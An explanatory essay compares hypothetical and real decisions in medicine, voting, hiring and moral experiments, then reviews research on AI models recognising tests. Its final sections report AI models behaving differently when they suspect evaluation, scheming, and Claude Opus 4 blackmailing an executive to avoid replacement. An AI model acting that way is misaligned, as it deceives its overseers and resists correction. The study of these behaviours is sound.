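Many studies of the know-do gap compared doctors' answers to vignettes with their ordinary consultations instead of using actors. Leonard and Masatu (2008), in *Using the Hawthorne Effect to Examine the Gap*, point out that this comparison relies on two untested assumptions. The first is that doctors with equal vignette scores are equally able to diagnose real patients, although some may be better at describing an examination than at carrying it out. The second is that doctors who do different amounts in practice would still differ if they saw the same patients. Using incognito actors removes the need for only the second assumption, because the doctors then see the same cases.

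Leonard and Masatu instead compared each doctor with himself or herself. In the Arusha region of Tanzania, they had tested 103 health workers on six vignettes and watched 80 of them in more than 1,100 consultations. They noticed that doctors worked harder when a medical colleague from the research team first sat in, then gradually returned to normal while the observer was still there. People's tendency to change their behaviour when watched is called the Hawthorne effect. To measure it, the team also interviewed patients as they left the consulting room, some before the observer arrived and some after.

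The average doctor completed about half of the recommended questions and examinations, and about ten percentage points more when the team first arrived. The doctors can't have learned anything in those few minutes, and they were seeing their usual patients, so they must already have been able to do more. This is better evidence of unused ability than a high vignette score, because the doctors did the extra work on real patients.

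Most doctors ordered more laboratory tests under observation, but those at one organisation, which people already suspected of selling patients unnecessary tests, ordered significantly fewer. Its doctors apparently knew what good practice was and moved towards it while a colleague was in the room. If doctors also treat a vignette as an inspection, their answers will show how they behave when they want a colleague's approval.

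### Motives, time and money

Leonard and Masatu attribute the gap between doctors' ability and their practice mainly to motivation. At some organisations the doctors barely changed their behaviour when the research team arrived, which the researchers take to mean that they were already working close to their best. In earlier work that the paper reviews, doctors practised closer to their ability where the head of the facility controlled staffing and money. Das and Hammer found that private doctors also practised closer to their ability than public doctors did.

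Supervision can be a formality. One Tanzanian doctor described a supervisor who stayed in his car and had the logbooks brought out to sign. The differences between organisations could have other causes, since doctors weren't assigned to employers at random.

Lack of time is a weaker explanation, at least in Bihar. Consultations there averaged 1.6 minutes for diarrhoea and 2.9 for pneumonia. But the practitioners saw only 17 to 20 patients a day and worked roughly 50 hours a week, so most could have spent far longer with each patient, even if patients tended to arrive together. Money may matter more, because over half of the practitioners without medical qualifications sold drugs as part of their work, and they couldn't sell any in a hypothetical case.

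A practitioner may also prescribe what he thinks the family wants. Wagner, Mohanan and colleagues (2024), in *What drives poor quality of care for child diarrhea?*, observe that most providers in developing countries know about rehydration salts, yet few prescribe them. In their experiment in India, actors posed as parents, and some said which treatment they preferred. They attribute about 42% of the underprescribing to providers' mistaken belief that patients don't want the salts, 6% to shortages and 5% to financial incentives. A vignette that leaves out what the parent seems to want can't show how much weight a practitioner gives it.

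### The case for vignettes

Vignettes cost much less than training actors to pose as patients, and a low score can't be blamed on sicker patients. Vignettes can also cover illnesses that appear in clinics too seldom for direct observation to be practical. *Validation of a New Method for Testing Provider Clinical Quality* gives the example of tuberculosis in Tanzania. *Methods to improve quality performance at scale in lower- and middle-income countries* describes a set of 20 vignettes covering nine conditions in the two Congos, and argues that carefully built vignettes match results from incognito patients better than medical records do.

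The American averages support that last claim, but vignettes can easily outperform medical records when doctors give advice without writing it down. In one study that Hrisos and colleagues reviewed, records captured 31% of the advice on smoking and 29% of the advice on alcohol, compared with 83% of blood pressure measurements. The advantage of vignettes over records is less obvious for tests and physical examinations, which doctors usually record.

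Some users also connect vignette scores with patients' health. *Clinical Utility of a Comprehensive, Whole Genome CMA Testing Platform in Pediatrics* cites earlier work in which a rise of 3% to 5% in scores accompanied better outcomes. If that holds up, it would be a strong argument for using vignettes to track groups of doctors. However, the same training programme could improve both scores and outcomes without the scores identifying which doctors had changed. The vignettes are also a commercial product owned by QURE Healthcare. *Randomized prospective trial to detect and distinguish between medication nonadherence, drug-drug interactions* calls them validated and discloses that several of its authors are affiliated with the company. Tests by people with no stake in the product would be more convincing.

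*Validation of a New Method for Testing Provider Clinical Quality* argues that vignettes are valid for measuring what providers know but much less effective for measuring what they do. Many recent studies build this view into their design. *The know-do gap in quality of health for chronic non-communicable diseases* (2022), which compared vignettes with visits by incognito actors for angina and diabetes in rural China, treats the vignette score as the doctor's knowledge and the difference between that score and the doctor's performance with the actor as the know-do gap. Under that definition, a mismatch between doctors' answers and their practice never counts against the vignette. The researchers conclude that the doctors aren't using what they know, when the vignette might have prompted them or rewarded a talent for describing care.

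Practice sometimes exceeds measured knowledge. In *Know-do gap for sick child care and drivers of knowledge and practice* (2023), 32% of Ethiopian health workers named blood in the stool as something to check in a child with diarrhoea, but 43% checked for it. The difference could be chance, but people may also do things by habit that they don't mention when asked, as the American doctors may have done.

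Most comparisons of vignettes with practice involve common outpatient complaints. In 2015, *Assessing Complex Emergency Management with Clinical Case-Vignettes* noted that nobody had validated vignettes for complex emergency care. *Surveys in clinical research* (2026) still describes most of the supporting evidence as coming from low-risk conditions, although researchers also use vignettes to study urgent decisions. It suggests basing vignettes on real patients and presenting them electronically. Actors can pose as patients with headaches but can't fake the blood pressure of someone in shock, so researchers will have to check emergency vignettes against the treatment of real patients.

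## Do choices change when they have real consequences?

Researchers outside medicine and law have also compared hypothetical choices with choices that took effect, or seemed to, in voting, shopping, hiring and a laboratory experiment with mice. In some comparisons, people considered the same factors in both settings but said yes more often in one. In others, they said yes about equally often but to different applicants.

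### Voting on new citizens

Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities held referendums on whether individual immigrants should become citizens. Voters received a leaflet with a short description of each applicant and accepted or rejected each one by secret ballot. Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015), in *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, compared these votes with their 2014 survey in the same municipalities. They knew from the leaflets what voters had read about each applicant, so they could put the same facts in the survey. Some voters in a small municipality may also have known an applicant personally, which the survey couldn't reproduce.

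The survey described invented immigrants by seven attributes: sex, country of origin, age, years in Switzerland, education, language skills and integration. Each of the 1,979 Swiss citizens in the sample completed ten tasks in one of five formats. The formats presented one or two applicants at a time, either in a paragraph, as on the leaflets, or in a table like a curriculum vitae, which researchers call a conjoint design. One of the table formats made respondents choose between two applicants, while the other four formats let them accept or reject each applicant. The researchers also gave the forced-choice format to students and staff at a university in Zurich.

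Hainmueller and colleagues estimated how many percentage points each attribute value added to an applicant's chance of rejection, compared with a reference value and with the other attributes held fixed. These estimates are close to cue weights, although they describe the average voter rather than any one person. Earlier tests of conjoint surveys in marketing had mostly compared predicted market shares with actual ones, and the two can match even when buyers choose for different reasons.

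In the referendums, country of origin mattered far more than anything else. Applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia were 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rejected than similar applicants from the Netherlands. A high level of education lowered the chance of rejection by about three points, and sex, age and years in the country made almost no difference. The table shows how closely each format reproduced the 21 effects.

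| Survey format | Average gap from referendums | Largest gap | Correlation between predictions | Accepted every applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two applicants in a table | 2 points | 9 points | 0.75 | 56% |
| Two in a table, forced choice | 4 points | 21 points | 0.58 | Not possible |
| Two applicants in paragraphs | 3 points | 15 points | 0.49 | 63% |
| One applicant in a table | 5 points | 19 points | 0.49 | 70% |
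| One applicant in a paragraph | 4 points | 17 points | 0.44 | 72% |
| Two in a table, forced choice, university sample | 7 points | 28 points | 0.23 | Not possible |

The format with two applicants in a table came closest to the real effects, and it reproduced the penalty for Turkish and Yugoslav applicants almost exactly. Its average gap of two points is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the real effects were close to zero and a survey that found no effects would have come close on those. The penalty for origin is a harder test. When people read about one applicant in a paragraph, none of the origin effects was statistically distinguishable from zero, even though this task looked most like the real leaflet.

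The correlations in the table are the lens model's matching index, G, for the survey and the referendums. G depends partly on which attributes tend to occur together among the applicants, so comparing the effect of each attribute separately is better evidence that the weights in the survey and the referendums matched.

Hainmueller and colleagues think that seeing two applicants made people pay more attention. People in the paired formats spent about 60% longer on the task and were less likely to accept everyone. Someone who accepts everyone gives no weight to origin, which pulls the average effect of origin towards zero. But the number of people who accepted everyone can't easily explain the whole difference between formats. Suppose the 17-point penalty in the best format came entirely from the 44% who rejected somebody. Only 28% rejected somebody in the worst format, so the penalty there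 should have been about 11 points. Those 28% may also have given origin less weight, although the estimates for a single format are imprecise.

The survey was much less accurate about the overall rejection rate. Its best format predicted that voters would reject about 21% of the real applicants, but they rejected 37%. A municipality could have used the survey to learn which applicants faced prejudice, but not to estimate reliably how many would be rejected. Because the ballots were secret, the study also can't show whether any individual voted the way they answered the survey.

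### What people say they would pay

The difference between 21% and 37% is a shift in level. In the regression equation for a doctor's judgements, a level shift changes only b₀, the starting level, so every judgement moves in the same direction by the same amount. A change in weights alters the b's that multiply the cues, so judgements rise for some cases and fall for others.

Economists have studied level shifts in surveys that ask how much people would pay for something they can't buy in a shop, such as a cleaner lake. People tend to state more than they would really pay, which economists call hypothetical bias. A 2005 meta-analysis by James Murphy and colleagues combined the results of 28 studies, with 83 comparisons of hypothetical and real payments. In the median comparison, people stated 1.35 times as much as they paid. The mean ratio was about 2.6 because a few comparisons had much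 higher ratios.

A ratio like this doesn't show whether people have changed what they value. Suppose a shopper buys a steak whenever this sum is above zero:

b₀ + b₁ × tender − b₂ × price

Here "tender" is 1 for a tender steak and 0 for an ordinary one. If b₀ is 2, b₁ is 1 and b₂ is 0.5, the shopper will pay up to $4 for an ordinary steak and $6 for a tender one. The next table shows two ways a hypothetical question could raise those amounts.

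| What changes when the shopper doesn't have to pay | Ordinary steak | Tender steak | Extra for tenderness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $4 | $6 | $2 |
| The starting level rises from 2 to 3 | $6 | $8 | $2 |
| The weight on price falls by half | $8 | $12 | $4 |

Jayson Lusk and Ted Schroeder ran an experiment of this kind with real beefsteaks in 2004. People who didn't have to pay said they would buy steak more often than paying participants did, so they overstated what a steak was worth to them. But the extra amount they said they would pay for a better steak generally did not differ significantly from the extra amount people paid with their own money. This result resembles the second row of the table more than the third. A butcher could have used the hypothetical answers to decide how much more to charge for tenderness, but would have ordered too much meat if he had used them to predict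 sales.

One way economists have tried to reduce the bias is to warn people about it before they answer, with a script known as cheap talk. Ronald Cummings and Laura Taylor found in 1999 that a long warning could remove the difference between hypothetical and real votes on donations, but later results were mixed. John List found that a warning worked on ordinary buyers of sports cards but not on experienced dealers.

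Another remedy is to ask people who say yes how sure they are, and to count only the confident ones. Karen Blumenschein and colleagues compared this method with cheap talk in 2008 by offering people a diabetes management programme, either for real or hypothetically. Counting only those who were "definitely sure" removed the bias, while cheap talk did not.

Both remedies are meant to correct the estimated number of buyers. Neither guarantees that the people still counted as buyers would actually buy, or that they care about the same features as real buyers. A researcher who wants to know how people weigh quality against price has to check that separately.

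### When a level shift looks like a change of weights

For yes-or-no decisions, a change in how often people say yes can also change how large a cue's effect appears. Suppose an employer gives each applicant a score, which varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1, and invites everyone above a threshold. A foreign name lowers the score by 0.5. If the employer invites 50% of otherwise identical applicants with local names, 31% of those with foreign names will get an invitation, a gap of 19 points. If the employer is more generous in a hypothetical exercise and invites 98% of those with local names, 94% of those with foreign names will get an invitation, and the gap shrinks to four points even though the employer gives the name the same weight.

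A researcher who finds a smaller effect in hypothetical cases than in real ones should check whether people also said yes much more often in the hypothetical cases. This matters in hiring, because employers can respond favourably to any number of applicants in a survey but can interview only a few.

### Employers and criminal records

Devah Pager sent pairs of young men to apply for entry-level jobs in Milwaukee, and one man in each pair claimed to have a criminal record. In *The Mark of a Criminal Record*, Pager (2003) used this method, called an audit, to measure how a record affected black and white applicants. Pager and Lincoln Quillian later arranged a telephone survey of the same employers. Interviewers described a hypothetical applicant named Chad, a 23-year-old with good references who had just served 12 months in prison for a drug offence, and asked how likely the employer would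 be to hire him. Chad was the same race as the men who had applied to that employer.

About 62% of the surveyed employers said they were somewhat or very likely to hire Chad, a hypothetical applicant with a criminal record. In the audit, employers called back 17% of the white men and 5% of the black men who had a record. There was almost no relation between an employer's survey answer and what that employer had done in the audit. Princeton University's *Employers not as open to hiring ex-cons as they claim* reports that these results raised strong doubts about using surveys to compare employers' likelihood of hiring.

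The difference in level is hard to interpret, because an employer can be willing to hire someone and still prefer another applicant. Employers called back only about 23% of the men without a record, so even if they had ignored criminal records, far fewer than 62% of the men with one would have got a call.

*Do Employers "Walk the Talk" After All?*, by Brauer, Day and Hammond, questions the evidence about individual employers. Only 156 employers had usable data from both the survey and the audit, and only 11 of them had called back the man with a record. The published figures imply that 7 of the 96 willing employers called him back, as did 4 of the 60 unwilling ones. If three or four more of the willing employers had called him back, the conclusion might have been quite different.

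Brauer and colleagues estimated how strongly employers' words should relate to their behaviour, then calculated the chance that a study like this would detect such a relation. Even for a strong relation, the chance was at most 66%, however they grouped the employers' answers. With the original grouping, the plausible difference in callback rates ranged from nine percentage points lower among willing employers to eight points higher. An eight-point difference would be a strong relation, given how rarely employers called anyone. Under three other groupings, including one that separated employers who were "very likely" to hire Chad from the rest, the researchers estimated a 76% to 81% probability that the more willing employers called back more often. They claim only that the study couldn't rule out that employers do what they say.

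The survey had no version of Chad without a criminal record, so it couldn't measure the weight employers gave to the record, but it does offer some evidence about race. According to Princeton University, more than 60% of employers said they were likely to hire Chad whatever his race, while in the audit the callback rate for white men was over three times that for black men. Employers being more generous to all applicants in the survey can't explain this difference. If race had lowered an applicant's score by the same amount in both settings, a rate of 60% for a white Chad would have meant about 33% for a black one. Race apparently counted for much less in the telephone survey than in the audit, although black and white applicants in the audit had visited different employers and the survey measured willingness to hire rather than callbacks.

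### German apprenticeships

Forster and Neugebauer (2024), in *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*, made the hypothetical and real tasks much more alike. They tested factorial surveys, vignette studies with a factorial design. A review they cite found that 45% of 441 such studies published between 1982 and 2018 aimed to approximate actual behaviour.

Forster and Neugebauer first sent 3,002 invented applications to employers advertising apprenticeships in Germany. They randomly varied whether the applicant had a German or a Turkish name and whether the applicant had dropped out of higher education. Eight weeks later they invited the same employers to an online survey, without mentioning the earlier application. The 480 who completed it each assessed eight applicants they knew were fictitious, based on a cover letter, a CV and a school certificate. At the end they saw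 all eight together and decided whom to invite.

| | Real applications | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Average share invited | 54% | 59% |
| Effect of a Turkish name | −7.0 points | −0.1 points |
| Effect of dropping out of higher education | +2.8 points | −5.0 points |

Employers discriminated against applicants with Turkish names in practice but showed no sign of it in the survey. They marked down dropouts in the survey but not in practice, where dropouts had a small advantage that could have been due to chance. The differences between the survey and the real applications were statistically significant for both attributes. A difference in the overall invitation rate can't explain them, because the rates were similar.

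The averages are close partly by coincidence. The survey, unlike the real applications, varied school grades and included applicants with a lower school qualification, whom employers invited 12 points less often. If both sets had contained the same mix of applicants, the averages might have been further apart.

The researchers repeated their analysis using only employers who chose apprentices on their own, only those who found the profiles realistic, and only the first profile each employer saw. None of these checks brought the survey results closer to the real decisions. The researchers also compared the two stages using only the 480 employers who took part in both, which removes the worry that a different kind of employer answered the survey. But this check is weak because each of these employers had received only one real application. By a rough calculation, the margin of error for the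 effect of a name is about nine points either way, which is larger than the effect itself. With one real application per employer, the study also can't compare the weights of individual employers, only average weights.

Other comparisons of surveys with real behaviour have had mixed results. Forster and Neugebauer mention a study by Wulff and Villadsen that also found ethnic discrimination in real hiring but not in a survey, although its survey respondents came from an online panel. Several studies outside hiring found that surveys reproduced the relative effects of features even when they got the overall level wrong, as in Switzerland. *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior* concludes that such surveys are unsuitable for studying hiring behaviour. The evidence supports this conclusion for ethnic discrimination, but two attributes in one labour market are a narrow basis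 for rejecting the method for every question about hiring.

### One mouse or five

Psychologists often study moral judgement with the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill a group of people unless someone diverts it towards a single person. Diverting it is the consequentialist choice, because it causes less harm overall. *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) tested whether people make the same choice when they think the harm is real.

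Researchers brought 192 students one at a time into a room with an electroshock machine connected to two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. An experimenter explained that the five mice would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. No mouse received a shock, but the students didn't know that. Another 83 students read a description of the same situation and said whether they would press the button.

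About 84% of the students in the room pressed the button, compared with 66% of those who only imagined being there. Students were about twice as likely to spare the single mouse when the choice was hypothetical. With samples of this size, the true difference could be from about 7 to 29 percentage points. The researchers drew both groups from the same student population but don't describe assigning people to them at random, so some of the difference may come from who was in each group rather than from the task.

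All the students had also rated ten written trolley-type dilemmas. Those who favoured the consequentialist choices were more likely to say they would press the button for the imaginary mice, but not significantly more likely to press it for the real ones. Their ratings did predict how quickly they acted in the room, how much they doubted their decision and how uncomfortable they felt.

Anthony Evans and Mark Brandt tested directly whether the ratings were more closely related to the imagined decisions than to the real ones, and found no significant difference. Bostyn and Roets (2019), in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, accept this but reply that the study had less than a 50% chance of detecting even a medium-sized difference. They add that the group making real decisions was large enough to give a 97% chance of detecting a relation as strong as the one found for imagined decisions.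 A strong relation with real decisions is therefore unlikely, but it remains unclear whether the relation is weaker than the one with imagined decisions.

Timing could also have produced a difference. The students who imagined the mice answered right after the ten dilemmas, and the question reminded them that they had just answered similar ones. The students in the room had rated the dilemmas one or two weeks earlier. Someone who has just approved of sacrificing one person for several may want to be consistent when asked about mice. The researchers could have ruled this out by making the students who imagined the mice wait as well.

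Dillon Plunkett and Joshua Greene made two further criticisms. First, they subtracted each student's rating of leaving the victims alone from the rating of the consequentialist choice, and found that the difference had a borderline relation with real behaviour. Bostyn and Roets object that this treats two separate attitudes as opposite ends of one scale. Second, Plunkett and Greene argue that trolley dilemmas are meant to reveal how people think, for instance by showing why they react differently to pulling a lever and pushing someone off a bridge, and not to sort individuals by how they will behave. In the terms used for doctors and judges, revealing how people think requires the cue weights to match in hypothetical and real cases, while sorting individuals requires the ranking of people to match.

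Colman, Gold and Pulford (2019), in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, noted that they had already studied trolley-type decisions with real consequences, such as redistributing meals donated to children. They also worried that deception might have made the students suspicious. Bostyn and Roets replied that they had asked the students how sure they were that no shock would follow, and that leaving out the most sceptical didn't change the results. Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019) defended hypothetical dilemmas even if they don't predict behaviour, because few people ever face such a choice but many judge those who do.

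The experiment can detect a shift in level but not a change in weights, because every student faced the same choice of one mouse or five. To measure a weight, the researchers would have to vary something, such as the number of mice in the larger cage, and compare its effect on real and imagined decisions.

### Why consequences might matter

The wish to look good is the most familiar explanation, and it fits the German employers' treatment of Turkish names. But it doesn't explain why they marked down dropouts only in the survey. It also predicts that the Swiss would have hidden their prejudice, but in the best format their answers showed nearly the full penalty for origin. Forster and Neugebauer tested the explanation by measuring each employer's tendency to give flattering answers about themselves. Employers with little of this tendency showed no more discrimination in the survey than the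 others. This is some evidence against the explanation, though a six-item questionnaire about general character may not identify people who become careful only when a question concerns ethnicity.

An employer may also discriminate without meaning to. A busy employer may read a German applicant's CV and skip a Turkish applicant's, yet treat the two equally in a survey that requires a decision on both. In the real applications, no reply counted as a rejection, so an unopened email would have looked the same as a deliberate refusal. The survey might therefore show accurately how employers decide when they consider every applicant, but miss discrimination in which applications they read.

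More attention could make survey answers less realistic if people make the real decision with less care. In Switzerland, answers from survey formats that held people's attention were closer to the referendum results. In Germany, employers who spent longer on the profiles gave answers no closer to real decisions than those who hurried. Swiss voters had a leaflet to read and a ballot to mark for each applicant, so a careful survey answer may have resembled a real vote. Recruiters may usually decide with much less care than they take over a survey.

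People can also be more or less accountable in a real case than in a hypothetical one. Swiss voters were anonymous at the ballot box, and a judge setting bail on paper for a student may have been more conscious of an audience than in court. But the students with the mice had an experimenter in the room, and most of the German employers shared hiring decisions with colleagues to whom they might have to justify an invitation.

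Another possible reason is the burden of acting. Inviting an applicant takes up staff time, and Forster and Neugebauer suggest that surveys may work better for actions that take little effort, such as forwarding an email. In a 2026 conference abstract, *When Do Factorial Survey Experiments Predict Real Behavior?*, Möller and Petzold propose a framework based on social norms and costs to explain why validation studies disagree so much. In the mouse experiment, declining to harm an imaginary mouse let a person avoid doing something unpleasant without hurting any animal, whereas declining in the room meant watching five other mice receive a shock.

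Researchers could separate these explanations by changing one condition at a time. In a 2019 paper, Judd Kessler, Corinne Low and Colin Sullivan described a way to add consequences to a hiring survey. Employers rated CVs they knew were invented, but the researchers used the ratings to match them with real job seekers, so careless or dishonest answers could lead to unsuitable matches. Giving half the employers this incentive and the other half an ordinary survey would show whether consequences change how employers weigh the information on a CV. The comparison wouldn't cover applications that employers never open.

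## Do AI models act differently when they take a case for a test?

A doctor who rates the same written case twice may remember the first rating. An AI model won't, because researchers can give it the case in a fresh conversation each time. They can repeat the case a thousand times to measure the model's consistency precisely, and they can change one cue while keeping every other word the same. But the model may also respond to the case looking like a test, a cue the researchers never meant to include.

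If so, tests can agree with one another and still mislead. In the equation for comparing a doctor's clinic and paper ratings, P marked the setting. For an AI model, a similar term, T, is 1 when the model treats a case as a test and 0 when it doesn't:

J = b₀ + b₁x₁ + T × (c₀ + c₁x₁) + e

Suppose J is how strongly an invented model leans towards refusing a request, and x₁ is how harmful the request is. If b₁ is 2 and c₁ is 3, each extra point of harm adds five points to J when the model treats the request as a test (T = 1) and two when it doesn't (T = 0). If researchers run ten different tests and the model treats each one as a test, they will find a weight of five every time and won't discover the weight of two.

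How far test results differ from deployment, the model's use by its actual users, then depends on how well the model tells the two apart and how much that changes its behaviour:

gap = (share of test cases treated as tests − share of real cases treated as tests) × effect of treating a case as a test

Suppose a model refuses 90% of the harmful requests it takes for tests and 70% of the others. If it takes 80% of test requests and 30% of real ones for tests, it will refuse 86% of harmful requests during testing and 76% in deployment. The gap is (0.8 − 0.3) × (90 − 70) = 10 percentage points. It disappears if the model behaves the same way whether or not it takes a request for a test, or if it takes equal shares of real and test requests for tests.

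"Evaluation awareness" covers both a model's ability to recognise a test and its stated belief that it is in one. Researchers measure the ability by asking the model whether it is being tested, and look for the belief in what it writes unprompted. Neither method shows whether the model behaves differently as a result.

### Can models pick out the tests?

In 2024, Anthropic's model Claude 3 Opus wrote during a task that someone might have inserted text to see whether it was paying attention. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) traces the research from that anecdote to the first systematic measurement, which Joe Needham and colleagues published in 2025. Needham's team asked nine leading models whether each of 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources came from a test or from deployment.

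AUROC, the usual score for this task, is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect recognition scores 1. The best score in Needham's study was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts in which a model used tools to carry out a task. Li and colleagues repeated the study with 12 models and 746 transcripts, many of them newer. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than the company's other tested models.

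Correlated cues can inflate these scores, just as they can make two doctors' policies look alike. Li and colleagues found that the AI model that wrote the replies accounted for 11% of the variation in how test-like real conversations appeared. Every model they asked rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most real. If the real conversations in a study come mostly from Claude and the tests don't, a model can score well by recognising Claude's style. Having another model rewrite the last few replies, the idea behind OpenAI's deployment simulation, did not remove the signs of the original model.

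Format can have the same effect, because tests often look like exam questions and real conversations look like chat. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 open models, which anyone can download and study. On Needham's chat transcripts, the best model scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. On a second set of 5,733 prompts, which varied format and purpose independently, the best score fell to 0.622. One model dropped from 0.676 on the transcripts to 0.508, barely better than guessing, because it had been recognising the format.

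Models also mistake real use for testing. In one of Li's experiments, when asked about real coding conversations, models answered "test" about half the time. The difference in the gap formula is therefore smaller than a model's success at spotting tests would suggest.

Whether a model says a task is a test also depends on how the question is worded. On two sets of realistic work tasks, GPT-5.4 answered "test" at most 5% of the time when asked about the motive for the task, but more than 89% of the time when asked about its origin. A model may class a task as both useful work and part of a test, and researchers can't tell from either answer which description affects its behaviour.

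### Do models mention tests unprompted?

Li and colleagues treat a model's ability to recognize tests when asked as an upper limit, since a model that can't do so when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. To find out what models do unprompted, researchers read the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write before answering.

How often models mention being tested varies widely. Li and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote about being in a test in up to a third of runs designed to detect scheming, a model's covert pursuit of its own goals. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate rose from 20% to 80% during training. Models that don't reason before answering mentioned tests less than 1% of the time, but perhaps only because they had nowhere to write it.

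Outsiders may also see less of a model's reasoning than its developer does, because companies often show only a summary. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of whether a model's values bias its answers, compared Claude Opus 4.8's full chains of thought with their summaries. Clear signs of evaluation awareness appeared in 5.1% of the full chains and 2.6% of the summaries. Weaker signs, such as a remark that the request might be a manipulation attempt, appeared in 53% of the full chains and 29% of the summaries.

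A mention of a test can also mean different things. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* compared cases in which Qwen3-32B, an open model, described a request as a test of its ability to follow instructions with cases in which it described one as a test of its limits. It complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it described a test of ability. A researcher who counted both as "aware" and averaged them might find no effect on behaviour.

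### What happens when only the framing changes?

To measure how framing affects a model's behaviour, researchers have to change only the framing. Nayan and colleagues gave a small open model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, 2,587 matched pairs of prompts. Each pair presented the same task once as real and once as hypothetical. Outright refusals fell from 16.5% to 10.7% when the task was presented as hypothetical. The margin of error on that 5.8-point drop is at most about two points either way, so chance can't explain it.

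However, the model complied about as often with hypothetical tasks (11.4%) as with real ones (11.2%). It refused hypothetical tasks less often but gave more ambiguous answers, which already made up 72% of the total. With so many ambiguous answers, the result depends heavily on how researchers classify them, and Nayan and colleagues acknowledge that they measured most effects on behaviour with a simple automatic rule.

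A hypothetical task is also not necessarily a test. If nobody will act on the answer, a refusal prevents no harm, so it may be reasonable for a model to refuse less often. The effect is also the opposite of the usual worry about safety tests, that models behave better in them than in deployment. Someone who tested this model only on hypothetical tasks would underestimate how often it refuses real ones.

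The researchers then gave 35 models harmful requests in four framings and compared each framing with the original wording. Of the 140 effects, 21 were statistically significant, and they varied in direction and size. Describing the situation as hypothetical raised one model's compliance by 30 points. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of requests in the original wording, 12.2% when told the situation was real, and 13.2% when told a grader would assess the answer.

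The effect of mentioning a grader depends on the comparison. On average, it makes models look almost five points safer than the original wording does, but one point less safe than the version presented as real. Perhaps any reminder that the answer matters makes these models more careful, whether it refers to a grader or to real consequences.

Nayan and colleagues also found that models that were better at recognising tests tended to change their compliance less with the framing (a correlation of −0.79). The models best at recognising tests may therefore not be the ones with the most misleading test results. But the framings included hypothetical situations as well as explicit tests, so the correlation doesn't isolate the effect of recognising a test.

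### Does it help to tell a model that a case is real?

In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) told models that they were deployed and then asked whether they were in an evaluation. The models still said yes 15% to 55% of the time. The rates were 13 to 27 percentage points higher when the text resembled a researcher's writing, with technical vocabulary and citations, than when it resembled an ordinary user's. For three models, the rates were 9 to 31 percentage points higher in versions that reason at length than in versions that don't.

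The models were right, since these were tests. The gap depends on whether they would give the same answer less often about real conversations, and Li's results suggest that the answer is also common in real coding work. The study still shows that researchers can't set T to 0 just by telling the model that it is deployed. An experiment that relies on this will probably underestimate how much treating a case as a test affects behaviour, because many of the supposedly real cases will still look like tests to the model.

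Baek and colleagues also propose that sycophancy, the tendency to give people what they seem to want, could explain why models behave differently in tests. This is an alternative to the familiar explanation that a scheming model hides its aims during a test so that nobody retrains it. A model that recognises a safety researcher's scenario might misbehave because such researchers find misbehaviour interesting. Baek and colleagues report that models they trained to be more sycophantic became more sensitive to signs of a test.

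If a model is scheming, it will behave worse in deployment than in tests, but if it is performing for researchers, it may behave better. Baek and colleagues admit that their evidence doesn't rule out scheming, because a scheming model might detect signs of a test and not act on all of them.

### What do the models' internals show?

Researchers can look for awareness of a test without relying on what a model writes. As an open model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. A probe combines those numbers into a single score meant to separate tests from ordinary use. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built probes for six open models from 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, a real user addressed the model in one prompt and an evaluator did so in the other.

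At the best layer, every model's probe separated test questions from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7. Choosing the best layer somewhat inflates this figure, and at some layers the probes did worse than chance. The models rarely mentioned a test, and at least 93.9% of each model's answers to questions from an honesty test contained no sign of one.

The probe's score also barely predicted which prompts would lead to such a mention. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and for four of the six models it was no higher than with a random combination of the numbers. This could mean that models register a test without writing about it, or that the probe detects something else that distinguishes test questions from chat.

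To find out whether the signal has any effect, researchers can add it to the model's internal numbers while the model writes, a method called steering. When Heidari and colleagues steered models towards "test", mentions of a test increased by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The signal can therefore influence what a model writes, even though the signal's natural variation hardly predicts the text.

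Steering can also change what models do, but not always in the same direction. Nayan and colleagues found that steering Llama-3.1-8B towards "test" raised the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points, and steering it towards "deployment" lowered the rate by the same amount. Random steering of the same kind had neither effect.

*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, by Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing organisation Apollo Research, describes the reverse in Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests much less and misbehaved more. This is what one would expect if it had been behaving well partly because the scenarios looked fake. Researchers therefore can't correct every model's test results in the same direction.

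### Did Claude blackmail because it took the case for real?

The best-known comparison of this kind comes from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), in which researchers gave AI models the role of an email assistant at an invented company. In one scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive planned to replace it that day and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 86% of runs, and in 96% when the researchers also gave it a goal that conflicted with the company's.

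The researchers then instructed Claude Opus 4 to first consider whether it was in a test. In 500 runs, it called the scenario real in 21.4%, called it a test in 64.8%, and took no position in the rest. The model used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it called the scenario real and 6.5% of those where it called the scenario a test.

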